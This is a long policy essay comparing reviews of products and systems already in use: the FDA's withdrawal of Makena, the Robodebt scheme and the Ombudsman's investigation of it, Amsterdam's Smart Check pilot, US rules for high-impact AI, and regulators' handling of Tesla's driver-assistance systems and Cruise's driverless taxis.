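With medicines, early review came first and regulators later loosened it. A company must normally show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions that have no good alternative treatment. This lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might win approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out. More than 80 percent of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs,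 according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that improvement on a surrogate does not reliably mean that patients feel better or live longer, and that the early trials are often small and lack a comparison group.

Before approval, a missing trial keeps a drug off the market, but after approval the drug stays on sale while the trial is unfinished. The company then has little reason to hurry a trial whose result could end its sales. Recruiting also becomes harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

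### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a small study suggested Makena made another premature birth less likely. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit.

In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw its approval of Makena. The maker exercised its right to a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime. The hearing took place in October 2022. Covis, which then owned the drug, offered to restrict it to high-risk patients and to run a new randomised trial on them, according to JD Supra. The outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to NPR's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* (2023). The official who presided at the hearing then wrote a report, and FDA rules for the case gave both sides until 6 March 2023 to respond.

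On 6 April 2023 the FDA's Commissioner, Robert Califf, and its chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, withdrew Makena's approval with immediate effect. The FDA's notice (2023) also covered eight generic versions. It was the first time the agency had formally forced out a drug with accelerated approval. In every earlier case, Fortune (2023) reports, the company had withdrawn the drug itself once the FDA made clear that it intended to act. The threat of forced withdrawal had therefore worked for three decades, but Makena's makers showed how long a company could keep selling a drug if it refused to withdraw it voluntarily.

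The veto held partly because the burden of proof stayed on the company. The FDA explains in *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* that it acted because Makena and its generics "are not shown to be effective". Officials did not have to prove that the drug never helped anyone, or that it had injured a particular patient. The drug could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, and a drug with risks and no demonstrated benefit fails the ordinary test for approval.

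Withdrawing Makena also didn't require breaking up a company. El Paso needed ten years to carry out the order against it because it had to separate a working company from a larger one. With Makena, the long wait came before the FDA's decision, after which nobody could lawfully distribute the drug.

Withdrawal left patients with no approved drug to prevent premature birth. Anjali Kaimal, an obstetrician on the advisory panel, wanted another trial but did not think doctors should keep giving the drug while it ran. She asked whether, for patients who feel powerless, "false hope" is any hope at all. Covis's offer combined further research with continued sale, but Kaimal treated them as separate questions, a distinction that is useful for other late reviews.

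### Overdue trials and the reform of 2022

The company behind Makena finished its confirmatory trial. In 2022 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined how often companies fail to finish theirs. The FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date, and four had trials running between five and nearly 12 years late.

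The office estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, two large public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money probably bought effective treatment, because a drug can work even if its trial is late, but nobody could say how much. The office also found that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13 percent of all accelerated approvals since 1992. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, when the programme was already under criticism.

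Congress changed the law in December 2022, between the Makena hearing and the final decision. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act made three changes that matter here:

- The FDA can insist that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug.
- Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months.
- The FDA can withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. The company gets notice, a meeting with the Commissioner or a deputy and a written appeal, in place of the kind of formal hearing that Makena had.

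The first of these does most to restore the FDA's bargaining position, because a company that still needs approval will set up a trial to get it. Patients who have already enrolled are also less affected when the drug reaches pharmacies. But the drug still goes on sale before the result is known, so the reform only shortens the period in which patients may be taking a drug that doesn't work.

There is little evidence yet on whether the reform has succeeded. Two cohort studies from 2025, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, follow cancer drugs approved from 1992 through 2022, and almost all of these drugs were approved too early for the rule on starting trials to affect them. An earlier study of delayed trials, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals,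 ended with a call for others to monitor whether delays would fall.

The HHS inspector general's office returned to the subject in January 2025 with *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, which examined 24 drugs and found problems with three. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees, and two are now off the market. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the report's judgement that the confirmatory trial, the main safeguard, "has been limited in execution", and that the FDA still has difficulty withdrawing drugs that fail. A confirmatory trial that starts on time will not help much if the FDA approves drugs over its own experts' objections and then can't withdraw them.

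### What early review costs

Moving a review forward makes everyone wait, including people with harmless products. Companies reported 3,087 mergers in the 1996 financial year, and most raised no concern. For a while the two agencies spent an average of 17 of the first 30 days deciding which would handle a deal, until a new procedure in 1995 cut the average to about ten.

Business lawyers also complained that the power to delay a merger let the agencies extract concessions they could not have won in court. Baer called this a "red herring" and said that only one dispute over whether a company had complied with a second request had reached a judge in 20 years. That record is weak reassurance, because a company that loses money with every week of delay may give in rather than sue.

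Patients can die while waiting for a medicine to be approved. *From Signal to Certainty* (2026), an article on chronic lung disease, describes the delay and expense of requiring two large trials before approval instead of one. A late-stage trial lasts about 38 months on average. The trials that support approval cost a median of $19 million each, and up to $77 million with more than 1,000 patients. Small companies may not attempt a second trial, particularly for rare diseases. The article favours a flexible standard, in which the FDA can accept less evidence at first if companies finish the later trials on time and the agency enforces the results.

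A calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a drug has a 40 percent chance of working. It will help 1,000 patients a year if it works and injure 500 a year if it doesn't, and helping one patient offsets injuring one. The confirmatory trial takes three years. Selling the drug during the trial helps an average of 0.4 × 1,000 × 3 = 1,200 patients. If the FDA removes a failed drug on the day the trial ends, early sale injures an average of 0.6 × 500 × 3 = 900, so it is better than waiting.

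If removal takes another year, the number injured also reaches 1,200, and selling the drug early gains nothing. If removal takes three and a half years, about as long as it took with Makena, the number is 1,950, and the FDA should have made patients wait for the trial.

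## Robodebt: a watchdog that reviewed the letters and left the scheme standing

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies but can only recommend changes, whereas the FDA could order Makena off the market. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme already in use. He asked for clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. The scheme was unlawful, and it continued for more than two years after his review.

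Officials called the scheme the Online Compliance Intervention, but most Australians know it as Robodebt. It was rule-based automation, not machine learning. The program compared two sets of records and divided one number by another, so anyone who knew the rule could work out what it would do.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office normally holds only an annual figure for each job. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, had compared the two for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the older process, in which staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year, asked people for payslips, and could require employers to hand over payroll records. They could spread an annual figure over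 the fortnights only after trying every other way to find the real amounts.

Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers for evidence and left the person to supply it. If the person didn't reply or left gaps, the program spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had reported.

Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, which averages $500 over 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, let the full benefit be $500 a fortnight, falling by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. In each of the 13 fortnights without work she was entitled to $500, and she received it. The program assumes that she earned $500 in those fortnights too, and calculates her entitlement as

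500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 300.

It calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. A ten percent recovery fee brings the bill to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, and Glenn noted that it sometimes favoured people whose pay varied. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. The burden of proof had moved from the department to them, and to disprove a debt they needed payslips from as far back as 2010, while the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years.

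### Legal advice before launch

Lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, considered the idea in late 2014. They advised that a debt calculated from averaged income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an official digest of the Royal Commission's later findings. Human Services also had a warning that year from its own analysts, who found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

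Social Services objected in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft brief to the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it. Social Services had reviewed the scheme before deployment and reached the right answer, but the paper ministers relied on did not include it.

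The rollout began in July 2015, when staff started applying the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases. The online system received about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and opened fully in September. Human Services planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, almost 40 times the old annual number.

The stages gave the department chances to stop. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 percent of people contacted the department after the first letter. In a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that about 60 percent of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. But the scheme's managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and on those measures it was going well.

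### What the Ombudsman examined

Complaints and press criticism grew quickly at the end of 2016. In January 2017 Human Services paused the system to make improvements (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, began an investigation the same month. The pause put him in a better position than most late reviewers, because the department would have to decide to restart the system.

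Glenn started from the complaints. Mr S, a security guard, had accepted the tax office's figure online because it was the correct total for the year. The program averaged it and billed him $3,777. Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but her employer's record covered the whole financial year, and she was billed $5,875. Both debts fell to zero on reassessment. Six people in Glenn's case studies, including these two, were billed $20,597 in total and owed $1,717 after reassessment. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a representative sample, but the errors were large. Human Services told Glenn that it had never estimated how many debts were too high.

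He criticised the department's communication in detail. Its early letters left out the review team's phone number. In them, the department asked people to "confirm" their income without explaining that confirming a correct annual total could inflate the debt. Staff in service centres often could not explain the calculation either.

Based on these findings, he made eight recommendations. He asked for clearer letters and screens, better staff training, more help for vulnerable people and another review of some recovery fees. He also wanted Human Services to obtain records from employers or banks when people could not reasonably get them. He recommended that, before expanding the system, the department evaluate it and consider how to avoid recovering too much. He did not recommend that the department stop averaging or obtain independent legal advice.

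The investigation did some good. Human Services began sending the first letters by registered post and gave people 28 days from receipt to answer, instead of 21 days from the date on the letter. It also passed more of the complicated cases to staff. People who understood the letter and found their payslips could avoid a false debt, but the program kept averaging the income of those who did not answer.

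### The question he left open

Glenn had the facts that made the scheme legally doubtful. In an appendix he explained that the law tests income fortnight by fortnight and that tax data aren't detailed enough for this. He also quoted the department's own guidance, which warned that averaging could give an incorrect result. Yet he said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. Even the $2,600 debt in the example was accurate by that standard, since the department had only an annual figure and divided it correctly.

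Glenn also wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". He was discussing how the program handled different kinds of income, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the whole scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises his conclusion in much that way. Human Services resumed the system after he reported. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that Glenn's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" by being unclear and abstaining from comment.

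Part of the explanation is that officials misled him. On 30 January 2017, after Glenn's staff sent Human Services an outline of the report, one of its officials told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report". He reasoned that the Ombudsman's office was short of time and could copy and paste wording the department supplied.

On 24 January, Social Services obtained new legal advice, a short email that answered a general question without details of what income information officials would use or for what period. When the Ombudsman's office asked on 19 February for any advice on averaging, the department's lawyers thought the request covered the 2014 advice, but the department sent only the new email.

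The Ombudsman's staff then noticed a line in the 2015 brief to the minister mentioning that the law would have to change, and they asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice and said that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet its concerns. The Royal Commission found that claim "plainly false".

In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services in 2017, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

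The deception does not entirely excuse the result. From 1 March, Glenn's office had the 2014 advice, a later email that seemed to contradict it, and an explanation written by the department under investigation. The Royal Commission found that he should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness by then, and that he failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither seeking nor recommending outside legal advice. He had no power to order the scheme to stop, but a public recommendation to consult the government's own senior lawyers would have been hard to ignore. The government consulted one of them in 2019 and soon stopped using averaging.

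### Tribunal rulings that cancelled one debt at a time

People could also challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report came out, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was. At most, it gave officials a reason to make enquiries. He also held that the department had to prove the debt, rather than the person having to disprove it.

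A Human Services lawyer advised against appealing the ruling and marked the case on the form as involving no important legal or policy principle. The department accepted the ruling for that one person and continued to use income averaging for others.

More defeats followed. One official warned that leaving such a decision uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By 19 April staff were compiling a list of ten decisions against the online system, and a manager told colleagues that "if we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct". Some of the ten may have been based on new evidence about a person's earnings, which would not have shown that the method was wrong.

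If Human Services had appealed its losses, the result could have been a judgment that applied to everyone. It accepted them instead, so each loss affected only one debt. Other people had little chance of learning about these decisions because the tribunal did not routinely publish first-instance welfare cases. The tribunal could overturn individual debts, and the department complied, but it could not stop the program that produced them.

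### The end of the scheme and its cost

In 2018 the Ombudsman's office again questioned whether averaging was legal, and officials replied that they were using the best available evidence. In April 2019, about seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had made "significant progress" on the eight recommendations, all of which it had accepted.

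Deanna Amato's lawsuit succeeded where the recommendations had not. She challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which could make a ruling on the law that the government could not confine to her case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November Human Services stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. The government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared her debt invalid.

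The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion, according to the Royal Commission. The commission also knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

Compensation came later, in two settlements. The first, reached before the Royal Commission began, paid about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. About 125,000 people will share it (The New Daily, 2026), an average of $3,800 each. Legal and administrative costs could bring the new settlement to $548.5 million. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

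The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Little of that was the cost of withdrawing the scheme. Refunds returned money the government should never have taken, and the amount grew each month the scheme ran. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017. At that point, Human Services could still have gone back to checking real payslips, though for far fewer people. Ministers would have lost the savings they had announced and faced some embarrassment.

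### Better information for the next watchdog

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It proposed a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and a log of what departments tell the Ombudsman's office during an investigation. It also recommended that departments track significant tribunal decisions and that the body replacing the tribunal publish them. According to the Parliament of Australia, a bill was meant to create the legal duty and strengthen the Ombudsman's powers to obtain information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

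With these rules in place, officials would have found it harder to withhold the 2014 advice. But even an Ombudsman who receives everything can only make recommendations. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions, but did not propose letting it halt them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran a small pilot of Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare benefit applications for closer investigation, and then dropped it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

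The city trained the model on past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out nationality and gender. It then measured how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often, so the developers reweighted the training examples until the gap shrank. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, still opposed the project.

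In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications for a few months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

Smart Check was easy to stop because the caseworkers were still there and knew how to do the job. The city had no wrongly collected debts to refund. After the pilot, Smart Check would stay off unless officials decided to adopt it, and their measurements gave them no reason to do so.

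Unlike Robodebt, which sent out bills, Smart Check suggested whom to investigate. Amsterdam's politicians were also unusually wary after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. But Human Services had comparable evidence from its own 2014 analysis and 2015 pilot, and still went ahead with Robodebt.

### The American deadline of April 2026

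A pilot can't help with systems that are already in full use. For those, the US government has tried a deadline. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had one year to put minimum safeguards in place:

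- testing before deployment and a written assessment of the system's likely effects;
- continued monitoring, with trained staff and human oversight;
- a way for people to appeal against decisions, and for users to give feedback.

An agency must stop using a system that still lacks these safeguards, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer has to explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The agency reports its waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publishes a summary.

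The deadline changes the default for systems in use, because an agency that takes no action to keep its system is supposed to switch it off. The weakness is that the agency judges itself. A chief AI officer works for the people who want to keep the system, much as the lawyers at Human Services did, and no outside body has to approve the waiver.

Agencies also decide whether a system counts as high-impact. If they end few uses, they may have brought their systems up to standard or classified the difficult ones as not high-impact, so the number of terminations and waivers means little without the reasons. The memorandum would probably not have covered Robodebt, since its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

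## Automated driving: recalls compared with permits

Under the 2025 memorandum, a federal agency decides for itself whether its AI system meets the government's safeguards. American carmakers similarly certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards before selling them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. California also requires a company to get permits before its driverless taxis carry passengers, and the state can suspend those permits.

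In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the taxi company Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In December, more than two years after NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards, and drivers kept using the system.

### How a recall works

NHTSA does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software steers. To act against a driver-assistance system, NHTSA therefore has to find a safety defect, usually in three steps:

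1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators check whether complaints and crash reports point to a real problem.
2. In an engineering analysis, they test vehicles, study crashes closely and compare the system with its rivals.
3. If they find a defect, NHTSA presses the manufacturer for a recall, meaning that it must notify owners and fix the fault for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but must then be ready to prove the defect in court.

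The cars normally stay on the road throughout.

### Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to supervise it constantly. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes what investigators found in 956 crashes. They set many aside because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or the evidence was unclear. In the largest remaining group, 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

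In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had passed Tesla's own checks that they were paying attention.

This supports the case for learning from use, since it is hard to learn on a test track how people behave once they trust a system. But some of the causes were visible from the start. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a system they could use in many conditions. When a driver corrected the steering, Autopilot's steering switched off, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the car could drive itself.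 A regulator with authority over the system before it was sold could have asked for a stronger attention check without waiting for crashes.

### Who had the evidence

NHTSA had to prove the defect, but Tesla had most of the data. For the 510 most recent crashes, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some of the crashes.

Tesla's own crash data was also incomplete. Its cars mostly report a crash only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and they need a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the report. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to American police. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla, so the true crash rate was uncertain.

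NHTSA got around this by studying how the crashes happened instead of relying on a rate. Building the case this way took up most of the time before the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) dates the start of the agency's meetings with Tesla about the findings to 16 October 2023, about 26 months after the investigation opened. Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later, on 12 December.

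### A recall by software update

Tesla could send the fix to its cars over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a garage. In the worked example, a cheaper remedy justified acting on weaker evidence. But the law requires NHTSA to establish a defect regardless of what the repair costs.

Software updates also ease repair much more than withdrawal. Tesla accepted that "the prominence and scope of the system's controls may be insufficient" to prevent misuse, and it strengthened them. Switching Autopilot off would have been just as easy technically, but owners would have lost a feature they had paid for and relied on. This makes a partial fix attractive to both the manufacturer and the regulator.

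In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation because Tesla had filed the recall, and the same day it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's own tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released related updates outside the recall.

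Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed, since it might have prevented many more. But NHTSA once again had to gather evidence while people used the system.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, can handle junctions and traffic lights, but it also needs constant supervision. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

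Drivers using Autopilot often had time to react but were not watching. In this investigation, NHTSA is asking whether even an attentive driver has enough warning to intervene. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. This probably helped drivers there, but it also means investigators are studying a system that changes as they work.

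NHTSA demanded more data from Tesla that December. According to Electrek, the investigation was still open in March 2026 and was one of three concurrent federal inquiries into Full Self-Driving. Another concerned how Tesla reports crashes.

The third inquiry, on driving in glare, fog or dust, had reached the engineering stage after 17 months. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023 that Tesla reported the following June. The day after reporting it, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' view is poor. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had hidden other crashes. According to Transport Topics, the upgraded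 inquiry could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall.

Crashes have continued in the meantime. In June, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths and noted that the public can learn little from redacted federal records. A report that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

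### Cruise's permits

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars can drive safely on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. If the DMV suspends the company's permit, the CPUC's permission is automatically suspended too.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, released its driverless ride service in stages. In June 2022 it received permission to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco at night, and that December it asked to do so throughout the city at all hours.

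The city objected. It had counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, reported in emergency calls from late May through December 2022, and said most involved Cruise. Some cars had blocked buses and trams, others had got in firefighters' way, and one had run over a hose. The city wanted limits on the number of cars and no driverless service downtown or at peak hours until performance improved.

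CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) gives the reasons for refusing. The CPUC shared the city's concerns but called the city's reports "anecdotes" and found them too weak to change the decision. It left judgements about driving ability to the DMV and set no limit on fleet size. Cruise needed the CPUC's approval to expand, but the rules for approval required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan and set no standard for how the cars had performed, so Cruise could not fail the review by driving badly.

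The city also calculated that Cruise's cars had far more injury crashes than human drivers. The CPUC objected that the figure was based on only six months and an estimated 790,000 miles, and did not account for differences between roads. The objection about distance is fair. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 790,000 miles, an equally safe fleet would still have two or more such crashes about 19 percent of the time. But a fleet twice as dangerous would have at most one about 53 percent of the time. The CPUC still found Cruise's record of five collisions without injury under its permit encouraging. With so little data, the result depended on who had the burden of proof, and Cruise did not have to prove that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

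The CPUC voted three to one on 10 August 2023 to approve the expansion. The city asked the commission to suspend the decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). About a week after the vote, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV then asked the company to halve its fleet.

### What Cruise withheld

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

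Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video at the meetings, but had not pointed out the dragging aloud. It found insufficient evidence to establish an intent to mislead officials. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In both accounts, nobody from Cruise told the officials what had happened after the first stop.

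Cruise also withheld information from the CPUC. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) records that a Cruise employee described the crash by telephone on 3 October and left out the dragging. The CPUC asked for video two days later and received the full version on 19 October. Cruise eventually paid a fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the information (Claims Journal, 2024). The fine was far smaller than the pedestrian's $8 million settlement (SFist, 2024), so it was unlikely on its own to deter a company of this size.

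The suspension on 24 October was a much heavier penalty. The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason made withholding evidence a ground for stopping the service. Officials who kept legal advice from the Australian Ombudsman had not risked having Robodebt stopped for it.

The order also shifted the burden of proof to Cruise, which had to stay off the road until it showed that it had corrected the problems. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. Makena's maker, by contrast, kept selling its drug for years while it waited for a hearing.

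When Cruise learned of the order, it said it would stop its driverless service in San Francisco, KQED reported. Within days it stopped service in other cities too (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*), and it later recalled its cars nationwide. The company bore most of the immediate loss. Passengers could still use buses, ordinary taxis and Waymo, a rival driverless service.

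### Comparing the delays

The difference in speed depends on when the clock starts.

| Clock starts with | Autopilot, to the recall | Cruise, to the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest incidents counted | almost six years (from January 2018) | 17 months (from May 2022) |
| A formal investigation or protest | 28 months (from August 2021) | almost nine months (from February 2023) |
| The crash that led to the suspension | – | 22 days (from 2 October 2023) |

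Cruise lost its permits sooner than Autopilot was recalled by every measure, but California looks faster than it was because the 22-day count starts after most of the warnings. Drivers could keep using Autopilot with more safeguards, while Cruise had to end its driverless service.

The permits were only part of the reason for this. Cruise had about 300 taxis on the road at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). It owned them all, while Tesla had sold its two million cars to people who drove them to work. The Cruise case also centered on one shocking injury, which was recorded on video and then partly concealed. Autopilot's record consisted of hundreds of crashes in which a human driver was supposed to be watching the road and shared the blame. If Cruise's cars had done nothing worse than block buses, the DMV might well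 have left the company's permits in place.

A closer test would compare similar driverless fleets, owned by their operators, in states with and without permits. Even so, the law clearly let the DMV act sooner than NHTSA could have. By 24 October the DMV had one well-documented crash and evidence that Cruise had withheld information, which was enough to act at once. NHTSA would have had to show that the crash revealed a defect and then obtain a recall.

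### The case for recalls

Selling cars first and correcting faults later gets useful technology to people sooner, and some suspected faults turn out to be minor. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Teslas after drivers complained of braking for no reason. It closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If the cars had needed clearance before sale, buyers would have waited four years. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect, but the complaints would have been a poor reason to keep those cars off the road.

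The evidence that earlier release prevents crashes is weaker. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but it typically counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. When the CPUC approved the taxis, Commissioner John Reynolds said he believed in their potential to make roads safer but conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare them with human drivers (CPUC (2023)).

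The claim that driverless cars help disabled people depends less on crash statistics. The National Federation of the Blind and the American Council of the Blind both supported Cruise's expansion, and other disability advocates told the CPUC that Waymo's cars offered more independence than ordinary ride-hailing. People who can't drive go without these benefits for as long as such a service is unavailable.

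But permits need not cause a long wait. The CPUC took almost eight months to decide on Cruise's request, though Cruise was mainly waiting for permission to charge for rides. During that time it could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started a commercial taxi service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its new Cybercabs. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) points out that the cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which are typically required of all vehicles. Tesla certified the cars itself. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification and of how much Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

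A company can also ask for an exemption from the standards before it begins. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, won approval in July 2026 to run paid taxis without human controls, according to Claims Journal (2026). Under Tesla's approach, the cars kept running while NHTSA checked whether the company had interpreted the rules correctly.

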